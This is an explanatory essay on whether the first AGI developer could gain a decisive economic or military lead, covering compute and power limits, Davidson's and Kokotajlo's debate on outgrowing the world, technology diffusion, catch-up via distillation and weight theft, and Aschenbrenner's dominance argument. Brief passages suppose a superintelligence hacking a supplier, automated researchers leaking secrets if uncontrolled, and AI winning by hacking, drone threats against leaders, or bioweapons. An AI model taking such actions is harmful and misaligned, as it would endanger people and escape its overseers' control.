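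Some algorithmic advances also bring large gains only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more when a developer has plenty of compute than when it has little. In the most extreme case in the paper's appendix, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available chips, and progress then stops until the developer gets more.

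Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets each chip do more work on the tasks AI already does. With a fixed number of chips, an explosion requires both. Without efficiency gains, the same chips would be spread over more and more tasks, and without capability gains, research would eventually be held up by the tasks that only people could do. Under central assumptions, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of two needed to keep progress accelerating, while capability exceeds its own threshold more than threefold.

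An explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The elasticity between research tasks, 0.61, comes from earlier growth models rather than new measurements. The result supports the view that AI labour might be able to sustain an explosion, but the model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't answer Whitfill and Wu's question about the chips needed for experiments.

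*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that laboratories answer this question directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. That would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Chips, power and construction today

Despite shortages, the world's AI computing capacity is still growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At that rate, it doubles about every seven months. Much of the growth comes from better chips, so the number of chip factories is growing more slowly.

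Money has not been scarce so far. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues reported that frontier AI companies were investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. NCEA's *The Rise of AI*, a late-2025 study by an American energy think tank that favours natural gas, counted over $1 trillion of private investment in AI infrastructure planned or on track. It put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, which needs about the output of a large nuclear reactor, at about $10 billion, plus another $20 billion for its processors.

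Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. NCEA estimated that AI and other digital demand would require 75 to 100 gigawatts of new American generating capacity by 2030. Developers often finish a large data centre in two or three years. Gas turbines can supply much of the power on a similar schedule, but new nuclear plants and the transmission lines that would bring in distant wind and solar power take five to ten years. NCEA saw no clear way to build transmission much faster. Some developers are building private power supplies to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

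NCEA supports gas, so its finding that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory is unsurprising, but events in 2026 give it some support. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year because of local opposition, according to The Economist. They had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. An AGI could quickly design a better power station, but construction would still have to wait for planning approval.

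### Whether chip production could double every year

If AGI arrived and demand for AI workers soared, chipmakers would have to expand much faster than they ever have. Researchers who study automated industry disagree about whether chipmakers could double their output of advanced chips every year with roughly today's technology.

Those who think chip production could grow fast enough could point out that chips would be a modest part of the machinery in an automated economy. By the estimate of the brain's computing power that Erdil and Besiroglu used, the computing for one AI worker costs about $15,000, less than many industrial robots. A small sector can grow quickly by drawing workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy. Starting more plants at once can also offset long construction times. If a chip factory takes two years to build and output has to double every year, the industry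 must always have three times its existing capacity under construction. If a factory takes three years, it must have seven times. Either would be expensive, but not obviously impossible if the whole economy was trying to expand the industry.

Sceptics doubt that more spending would speed up such a complicated industry. Printing the finest circuits on the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Its suppliers and the makers of the memory that AI chips need would also have to double their output every year. They might manage the first doubling by using spare capacity and diverting parts from other products. By the fourth, they would have to produce 16 times their original output and would have no more parts to divert.

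Older chip designs may partly ease the chip shortage, because manufacturers can make them without the most advanced lithography. But they do less computing per unit of electricity, so relying on them would shift part of the shortage from chips to power. The size of the shortage also depends on how efficient AGI is. If AGI needed a thousand times as much computing as the brain estimate implies, a single AI worker would require $15 million of chips, and chip production could hold back the whole economy until the software improved.

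### Whether shortages would cap growth or delay it

In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software doubles output once. After that, output grows at the same rate as physical inputs, so if infrastructure doubled every two years, the economy would too. Physical inputs therefore cap growth only if something stops them from growing, and AGI might help to build them by running construction sites and factories. How fast it could do so depends on automated industry rather than on software.

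When chips or electricity run short, their prices rise, and investors make more money by supplying them. Users also look for substitutes, as data center developers have done by installing gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. They usually find more substitutes over years than over weeks, so an elasticity of substitution measured over a short period may exaggerate how much a shortage limits growth in the long run. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that people who predict physical bottlenecks rarely say how much growth those bottlenecks would still allow. In their model, growth falls only slightly when AI workers take a few years to become ready after the investment is made.

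That model assumes that money will eventually produce the capacity, which may not be true where a local veto or a sole supplier is the obstacle. Spending on compute also can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. If AI didn't raise output quickly enough to pay for the next round of chips, the world would "run out of GDP", as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts it. The economic loop described earlier could prevent this, and a single company's revenue can drive that loop for a while without visibly affecting national output.

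Even a temporary shortage could decide the race. If the first mover had to wait three years for power stations and chip factories, a rival nine months behind would have time to build its own AGI before the leader turned its software into industrial strength. But a chip shortage could also protect a leader that already owned most of the chips. If China copied America's best system, at the current ratio of AI computing power it could run only one AI worker for every 16 in the United States.

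## The view that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

If the leader kept most of the world's AI workers to itself for a while, its economy might grow so much faster than everyone else's that it ended up producing nearly everything. Tom Davidson makes the fullest case for this in an essay that Forethought published in August 2025. He calls the essay speculative and leaves war aside to ask what growth alone could achieve.

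### How a lead in size would grow

Davidson starts from the hyperbolic formula given earlier, in which an economy grows faster the larger it is. Suppose one of two isolated economies is twice the size of the other and initially grows by 2 percent a year. After 40 years it is five times its original size, while the smaller one has grown by only two thirds, so a 2-to-1 lead has become 6-to-1.

The formula implies that if the leader starts r times as large as its rival, it will be (r − 1)u + 1 times as large once its own economy has grown u-fold. In the example, r is 2 and u is 5, so the leader becomes 6 times as large as its rival.

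Growth would have to become very fast for the leader to end up with almost all economic output. Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, the rival is 14 years behind, and it stays 14 years behind if it follows the same path. Once economies on that path double every two years, a 14-year lag amounts to seven doublings. Forethought calculates that the leader is then 128 times as large as its rival, which gives it over 99 percent of their combined output. Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks.

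A delay matters much less if the growth rate rises and then levels off. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that growth in rich countries rises to 18 percent a year and that poor countries automate ten years later. Average income in the developing world ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. If growth then stayed at 18 percent everywhere, the relative gap would stop widening. By the same arithmetic, a rival nine months behind would produce about 12 percent less than it would have without the delay, a disadvantage too small to be decisive.

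### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson argues that because countries trade, the largest trading bloc would grow fastest, rather than the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time and all the others traded with each other but not with the United States, the American share would fall below 6 percent under the formula by the time the rest of the world had grown eightfold.

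America could avoid this by trading too, but Forethought doubts that it could bargain its way to more than half of world output, because it would fall behind without a deal and so could not demand most of the gains. The natural compromise would leave each country's share about the same, and a century of trade has not given America a majority.

A country that already produced more than half of world output could stop trading and still outgrow the others. Davidson thinks AGI might lift the United States that far, and he compares it with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 percent. Because eight times America's 25 percent share would exceed 100 percent, he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which is now 1 to 3. If American output grew eightfold while the rest stood still, the ratio would be 8 to 3, giving the United States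 a little over 70 percent of world output. China starts at 1 to 4 and would reach two thirds with the same growth.

Britain is a loose comparison because its rise took from 1500 to 1900, and well over half of that period came before steam-powered industry. America would have to make the same relative gain in a decade, about 40 times as fast.

A group of allies might not have to wait. Davidson's list of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already adds up to about 50.5 percent of world output. But such a thin majority would take a long time to matter, as the rule above shows:

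| Leader's starting share | Growth needed to reach 99 percent of world output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 4,850-fold | 12.2 |
| 60% | 196-fold | 7.6 |
| 67% | 98-fold | 6.6 |
| 73% | 59-fold | 5.9 |

If the allies started at 50.5 percent and growth hit a limit after their economy had expanded a hundredfold, they would finish with about 75 percent. That would be a commanding position, but far from the near-total share Davidson has in mind. The allies would end up with a larger share if they kept AGI from everyone else, because their share would rise before the two blocs began growing by the same formula.

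### The cost of cutting off trade

No country can make everything it needs. Chip production in particular involves many steps in different countries, and a country that tried to do them all alone would suffer a massive short-term fall in output. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. Suppose the United States had 60 percent of world output and a break in trade cut every country's output by two thirds. The United States would still have 60 percent of the total, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would return to its old size in about 19 months.

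The leader might not need to carry out the threat. Other countries would lose a great deal from a break too, so they might agree to trade on terms that let the leader keep pulling ahead. The leader could also withdraw gradually, which Davidson considers especially plausible. Its economy would then grow more slowly than it otherwise would, but never shrink.

In his example both sides lose equally, but they might not. If the leader's output fell by two thirds and everyone else's by only half, its share would drop from 60 percent to 50 percent and its advantage would be gone. The leader would be especially exposed if its robots and data centres relied on foreign parts.

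### German factories and American AI

The objection that Davidson finds most convincing is that copying is easier than inventing. A leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy the product and take it apart. A company that sells an advanced machine abroad gets paid for the machine and has little reason to care that the buyer's whole country may learn from it. To stop this copying, as Forethought points out, the leader's government would have to ban sales that its own companies wanted to make, or somehow make foreigners pay for everything they learned.

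Either policy would leave the country poorer in the short run than free trade would. Many Americans would also dislike shutting out friendly democracies to dominate them. Davidson therefore distinguishes between a country that tries to get as rich as possible, which he expects to let a lot of technology spread, and one that tries to produce the largest possible share of world output.

He illustrates this with a German factory. Suppose only American companies have superintelligent AI. They can sell vast amounts of cognitive work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. AI is worth most where it can direct workers and machines, so American companies compete to sell it abroad. German workers follow an American AI's instructions to make better robots with their existing machines. Those robots, and the next generation they build, are in Germany.

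Davidson concludes that most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States, even if America had a big lead in AI. The American government could forbid companies to sell AI services abroad, but the companies would lose much revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. If several American companies competed for customers in Germany, for example, the Germans might keep most of the gains, whereas a single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of them. Either way, German output would count towards German GDP, and the German government could tax it.

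The argument works best for countries that already have good factories and can afford robots. Coefficient Giving estimates that a country where automation is ten times less attractive, because wages are low or machines are expensive to run, will automate about ten years late if machine costs halve every three years. A German carmaker might automate almost as soon as an American one, while a garment factory in Ethiopia might not automate until robots became cheaper than its workers.

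American companies might use their profits to buy foreign factories, so a factory's location would not determine who owned it. They might also instruct their AI not to help foreigners copy the technology. Davidson leaves both possibilities open.

### Who might try to outgrow the world

Davidson suggests two ways the necessary effort might come about. A small group might seize power in the leading country, replace officials with obedient AI, and block any trade that helped foreigners catch up. Or the United States and its allies might extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks the second is more likely. China and its partners could do the same if China led in AI.

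An alliance would have to hold together to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of world output, 51 of whom join up and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that some would take the risk, that AI might help them make binding promises, that a shared ideology could keep allies together, and that a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing.

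His reply about governments is not very reassuring if a small group has already seized the government, because that group might decide it no longer needed the rest of the country. Ideology may not hold an alliance together either. If the European Union left, the remaining allies on Davidson's list would have only about 36 percent of world output.

Davidson has since become more worried for America's own allies. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Gultasli asked him about his more recent claim that the United States might eventually produce 99 percent of world output. Davidson pointed to America's lead in AI companies and data centres, and said that the American government was already beginning to influence who could use the best models. He wants allies to demand access in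 return for their help with the chip supply chain. His earlier Forethought essay, which made the 99 percent claim, argues that they should be willing to side with China if America refuses, which means that an alliance meant to outgrow China could lose members to it.

### Whether one company could do it

A company could avoid some of these problems because it can refuse any deal that helps its rivals. Davidson considers it unlikely that one company would outgrow the world, but more plausible than it sounds. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else, then protect it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors.

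That would give the company almost all of the world's thinking but very little of its machinery. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, roughly four times annual world output. A company spending $1 trillion a year could never buy more than half of that, so it would need machines that could build more machines. Suppose it acquired $1 trillion of these machines nine months before a rival matched its AI. If their number doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion when the rival caught up, more than all the productive physical capital owned by the rest of the world.

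If the machines doubled once a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI, the company would have only $1.7 trillion. Davidson has also suggested that the recent gap between American AI companies is closer to three months. With a lead that short, the machines would have to double every ten days to double nine times.

Davidson at first bet against monthly doubling. He later added a note saying that the scenario seemed more plausible to him, because he should have considered how fast machines could multiply after a software intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be far more capable than the first AGI.

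He originally reasoned that engineers learn mainly by building things. If rivals got equally good AI while they still had more machinery, they would build more in their next doubling than the company had ever built, so they would learn more and stay ahead. He now accepts that smarter AI could learn more from each machine. The company would also have gone through several generations of machines, using lessons from each to design the next, while its rivals built one large generation at once.

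In Davidson's revised scenario, a company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of machinery and a doubling time that starts at one month and keeps getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would finish with $16 trillion of machinery. If each doubling took about 13 percent less time than the one before, the company could fit eleven doublings into the six months and again reach $512 trillion. He would still bet against the company, because its own government would have to let it build an industrial base larger than the country's, which seems improbable while that government can still stop it.

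Comparing capital by dollar value may make the company's task look harder than it is, because many of today's machines and buildings would be of little use in an economy run by robots. A company with the best automated factories might pull ahead well before it owned half of the world's capital by value.

### Kokotajlo's case for a small country

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks outgrowing the world would be much easier. In an exchange with Davidson after the essay came out, he argued that China, or perhaps even Israel, could do it with a six-month lead if AI progress was fast enough and nobody attacked or blockaded the leader. He thought a single company might manage it too.

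Kokotajlo was not very worried about copying. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he had argued that Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home because a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project. He had also argued that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, and in the exchange he applied this point to copying products. Suppose a leader makes progress at a hundred times today's speed, and a foreign company without advanced AI needs a year to learn how to copy its latest robot. By then the leader has made a century's worth of progress at today's pace, and the copy is obsolete.

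Davidson objected that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because people copying a technology have a working example to study. He and Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining different situations. Kokotajlo assumed that only one country had superintelligence, while Davidson assumed that German companies could use American AI, or Chinese AI that was a few months behind.

A few months could still be a large gap. Davidson estimated that if AI improved as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, a six-month lead would be equivalent to having a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He conceded that German companies using Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up. They would do better with American AI, if American companies were willing to sell it to them for that purpose. A company that made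 both the AI and the robots would have good reason to refuse, but one that only sold AI might give German manufacturers the same help as American ones.

Kokotajlo's example of Israel shows how much his argument depends on the size of the lead. He first gave Israel a six-month lead and 5 percent of the world's AI chips, then noticed that the United States, with over ten times as many chips, would catch up quickly. So he assumed that the United States needed another six months, which he admitted was unlikely. Israel could then sell software, drugs and video games abroad and spend the money on minerals and machinery. While the United States was converting its first factories to make robots, Israel's advanced factories would already be mass-producing robots and weapons.

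### What divides them

Davidson expects the software explosion to slow eventually, which would let other countries build equally good AI. If automated industry still had years of growth ahead, they might then catch up in manufacturing too. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap. He thinks that by the time rivals matched the leader's AI, the leader would already own more than half of the machinery that mattered for further growth. Davidson agrees that a leader in that position could outgrow the world, but he is less confident that the number of machines would double in under three months so soon.

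*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes how such a rapid build-up might begin. Countries have converted civilian factories to military production in wartime, and a superintelligence might do something similar using today's robots. Until it had enough robots, it could use phones to coach unskilled workers through construction jobs. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic machines within three months at between 5 and 50 percent, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 percent. Even at 50 percent, a leader would be as likely as not to need slower methods.

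They also disagreed about how much existing companies could demand for their help. Davidson's example was the lithography company ASML. If the leader offered ASML a bad deal, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could overcome ASML's refusal by hacking the company, buying it, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because much of the crucial knowledge is on computers with no internet connection or in employees' heads. He also thought that starting again with ASML's suppliers would delay the leader by many months.

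Sabotage could change that. If the leader could stop everyone else from building superintelligence for years, ASML could not wait for a runner-up and would have to accept whatever the leader offered. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument on Kokotajlo's side. Sabotage would also take the scenario beyond economic growth, since a government that caught the leader sabotaging its AI projects might retaliate.

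Kokotajlo does not think an economic lead would last forever on its own. He expects the rest of the world to catch up unless the leader eventually uses its lead to take territory or resources in space.

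## The view that technological leads fade

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how long a leader could stay ahead, but both assume that having the best AI first would be a large advantage. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts this. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about past industrial revolutions. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the countries that came out ahead had spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and had not necessarily monopolised the newest inventions.

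A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, keeps improving for decades and has many uses in many industries. Its full benefits come only when other technologies change along with it, which is the main reason it spreads so slowly.

### What happened with electricity

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses electricity as its main historical case. Inventors had produced a practical dynamo by 1871 and a steam turbine generator by 1884. At the time, a typical factory ran on one large steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor, which required tearing out the shafts and belts and having better machine tools. Firms also needed people who understood the new equipment, and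 electrical engineering had to develop as a profession before ordinary companies could hire them.

Armed forces were just as slow to benefit from electricity. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but it had little electrical industry to build on. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and Britain gained far more military strength from electricity than Russia did.

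This history shows that being first with an application can matter little, but not that followers always catch up. Ding and Dafoe reject the common view that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards, and they expect countries with strong industries and many engineers to benefit most for a long time. On their theory, the country that used AGI most widely would gain the most from it, whether or not that country built it.

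According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because more of its training institutions meet a basic standard of quality. He therefore advises Washington to train more AI engineers rather than concentrate on restricting China's access to technology. An early 2026 interview with him in the South China Morning Post, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

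AGI would probably make new technology spread faster, though not instantly. Ding's explanation relies heavily on the supply of engineers, and any country with access to AGI could use it to do the work of many engineers. But a factory owner in 1890 with unlimited electrical engineers would still have had to buy new motors and rebuild the factory. Countries with capital and modern factories would therefore probably keep part of their advantage.

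### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI. They divide a technology's progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. The legal-scholarship journal Jotwell illustrates these stages with legal research. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

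Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that diffusion lags decades behind technical capability in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, because there is a limit to how fast institutions and regulators can change. They also regard exam and benchmark scores as poor predictors of economic effect. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, placing it alongside electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

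Narayanan and Kapoor have since written *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up misunderstandings, and they plan to publish a book in 2027. People can use a new chatbot on the day a company releases it, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue, according to daily.dev's summary of the guide, that integrating it into how people work still takes time. They also explain why they find it hard to compromise with the *AI 2027* forecasters, who make very different assumptions about what causes technology and society to change.

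If AI took 20 years to spread through hospitals, factories and government offices, a country that got it seven months after the first mover would have plenty of time to overtake. This is the strongest reason to think that a short lead in AGI would not be decisive. However, the evidence for slow adoption comes from technologies that people had to learn to use. An AGI that could do a whole job might need no more reorganisation than a new employee does, and new companies could build themselves around it from the start. Rules about who may prescribe drugs or operate a power grid would still slow adoption, though a government determined to win could relax them.

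### How rivals catch up

Followers have several ways to shorten a lead. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines whether some of these could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Published results help rivals even when they leave out the details, because they show that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The first highly capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, whereas an open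 model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Newcomers can also catch up quickly. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies took only about six months to get close to the best open models.

Ideas spread between companies when staff change jobs and when researchers gossip. But leading companies also gain ideas this way, and the richest companies can outbid the others for talent. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

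A follower can also send a rival's model many thousands of prompts and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. One actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts for this purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Ho reports that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, while 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1.

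Ho thinks distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small distilled models lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a difficult science test, while a distilled model of nearly the same active size scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8 percent. Distillation also requires access to the leader's model, which the leader can refuse.

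A follower could avoid the whole cost of training a model by stealing the leader's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which fit in a computer file. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop the best-resourced state attackers. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it very unlikely that a company could reach level four or five within a few months. A government that stole the weights would have the leader's AI at once, but would still need chips to run it and skilled people to improve it.

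Hardware is much harder to copy. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of aircraft engines. China's defence firms still lag behind the best producers, despite decades of government support, because research is expensive and much of the skill comes from experience in manufacturing. A rival that took apart an advanced chip or robot might learn its design and still be unable to make one. The leader's advantage might therefore last longer if it moved from software into factories.

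Finally, rivals may make the same discovery on their own, since they start from the same published science. Ho points out that, of the routes he considers, only this one could put a follower ahead, because copying and distillation can do little more than help it catch up. He doubts that companies with less compute will innovate faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed most of the major advances behind today's models.

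Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that followers may also catch up if each further increase in compute and data brings a smaller improvement. The leader would then have to spend more and more to stay ahead, while followers made cheaper gains. They add that AI might prevent this slowdown by finding more efficient algorithms.

### How far behind the followers are

Several organisations have measured how long followers take to reach the leaders' earlier results:

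| Follower | Period or date | What the tests cover | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | Since 2023 | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Open-weight models | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
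| Open-weight models | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The July figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI made the other measurements. The open-weight and Chinese figures overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States.

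Epoch AI got the four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. A stricter test, requiring the open model to score higher than the closed one, would give a lag of six months. Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

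AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that these results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large advances seen in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

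Newer results suggest that the cyber gap has not closed. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, as reported in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures close to seven months for both September and October.

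These lags all measure how long followers took to match earlier frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier, which is harder to estimate because it depends on future compute and talent. So far, individual advances have spread within months, but the United States has stayed ahead because American companies have released a better model by the time followers match the last one.

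A follower might still win the contest that Ding describes, because companies might use a slightly worse but cheaper model much more widely. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated the cost of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $0.28. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks. For difficult work, quality has mattered more. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite its fame. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar.

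### How much output a delay would cost

A lag of several months is harmless to a follower in an economy that grows slowly. If the follower takes the same path as the leader after a fixed delay, and both are growing at a steady rate, the ratio between their outputs is:

Leader's output / follower's output = 2^(delay / doubling time)

The same delay produces very different gaps as growth speeds up:

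| Growth of both economies | Ratio with a three-month delay | Ratio with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 1.007 | 1.015 |
| 30 percent a year | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Doubling every year | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| Doubling every three months | 2 | 4 |
| Doubling every month | 8 | 64 |

These figures are the main reply to people who expect leads to fade. If output doubled every month, the leader would produce 64 times as much as a follower six months behind, even if the follower copied just as quickly as before.

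The gap would widen unless followers shortened their delay as fast as the doubling time fell. If the doubling time went from a year to a month, a six-month delay would have to shrink to about two weeks. AI could help followers copy faster, but some steps take time even when they know what to do. Ho uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. In an economy that doubled monthly, that delay alone would leave the follower with an eighth of the leader's output, unless faster chips shortened the run.

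The model of catch-up growth from the previous section, in which poor countries automate ten years late, shows how such a gap could open. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Over 15 years, the share of tasks that machines perform in rich countries rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth rises with that share, so the income gap widens while rich countries are automating and poor countries have not yet started.

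The ten-year delay is a guess based partly on work by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones after six to eight years. New technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use them has widened. This fits Ding's argument, since access to a technology did not guarantee its widespread use. It also suggests that the lags measured for AI models may be much shorter than the lags in using them widely. China has far more factories and engineers than a poor country, so the ten-year figure would not be a good estimate of its delay.

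The size of the gap depends on how long fast growth lasts. If both economies eventually slowed to 3 percent a year and the follower was still six months behind on the same path, the leader's advantage would fall back to 1.5 percent. But in the catch-up model, poor countries might never recover if everyone kept growing at the same high rate. A leader 64 times as productive as its rival might also use even a few months to prevent the rival from ever catching up.

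### Whether automated laboratories would leak less

Followers have kept up partly because human researchers talk, publish and change employers. Bostrom argued that an AI project might keep its secrets better. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, explains his reasoning: members of a human organisation have their own interests and may betray it, while the parts of an AI system could all share the same goals. Even a rival that learned the leader's method would need time to change its own equipment and designs.

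Wu objects that secrecy can't prevent independent discovery, and that the leader might run into diminishing returns while others catch up. Bostrom's argument also requires the company to control its AI well enough that none of its automated researchers pass secrets to outsiders.

Automation would nevertheless remove some of the ways rivals now learn. Competitors would have fewer people to hire from a laboratory with few human researchers. If the laboratory kept its best model for internal use, nobody outside could distill it, although the laboratory would give up revenue from selling access. It could also run more AI researchers than a rival with fewer chips. Ho expects this to become important within a few years and thinks it could widen the gap between companies even if their relative compute stayed the same.

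Theft would become more rewarding, however. Today a thief who takes a model's weights doesn't get the researchers who know how to improve it. In a fully automated laboratory, the weights would contain most of that expertise, and the thief could run the model on its own chips to continue the research. It would have to act quickly or steal repeatedly, because the model would soon be outdated. If AI were improving ten times as fast as it is now, a model would be as outdated after one month as a ten-month-old model is today.

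## The view that the leader would gain military dominance

A leader whose rivals were months from catching up might use that time to build weapons they could not defend against. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for this view in Situational Awareness, arguing that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it.

### A century of weapons research in ten years

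Aschenbrenner imagines billions of AI scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, inventing weapons day and night. He thinks they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

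Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had months to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. The coalition nevertheless won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

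Like Kokotajlo in 2019, Aschenbrenner reasons that when research speeds up this much, a short lead becomes worth decades of ordinary progress. He estimates that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly. For a six-month lead to be worth 25 years of weapons research, research would have to be 50 times as fast as it is now. But he thinks the first superintelligent systems might win without a whole new generation of weapons, by hacking, threatening every enemy leader with a modest swarm of drones, or using new biological weapons.

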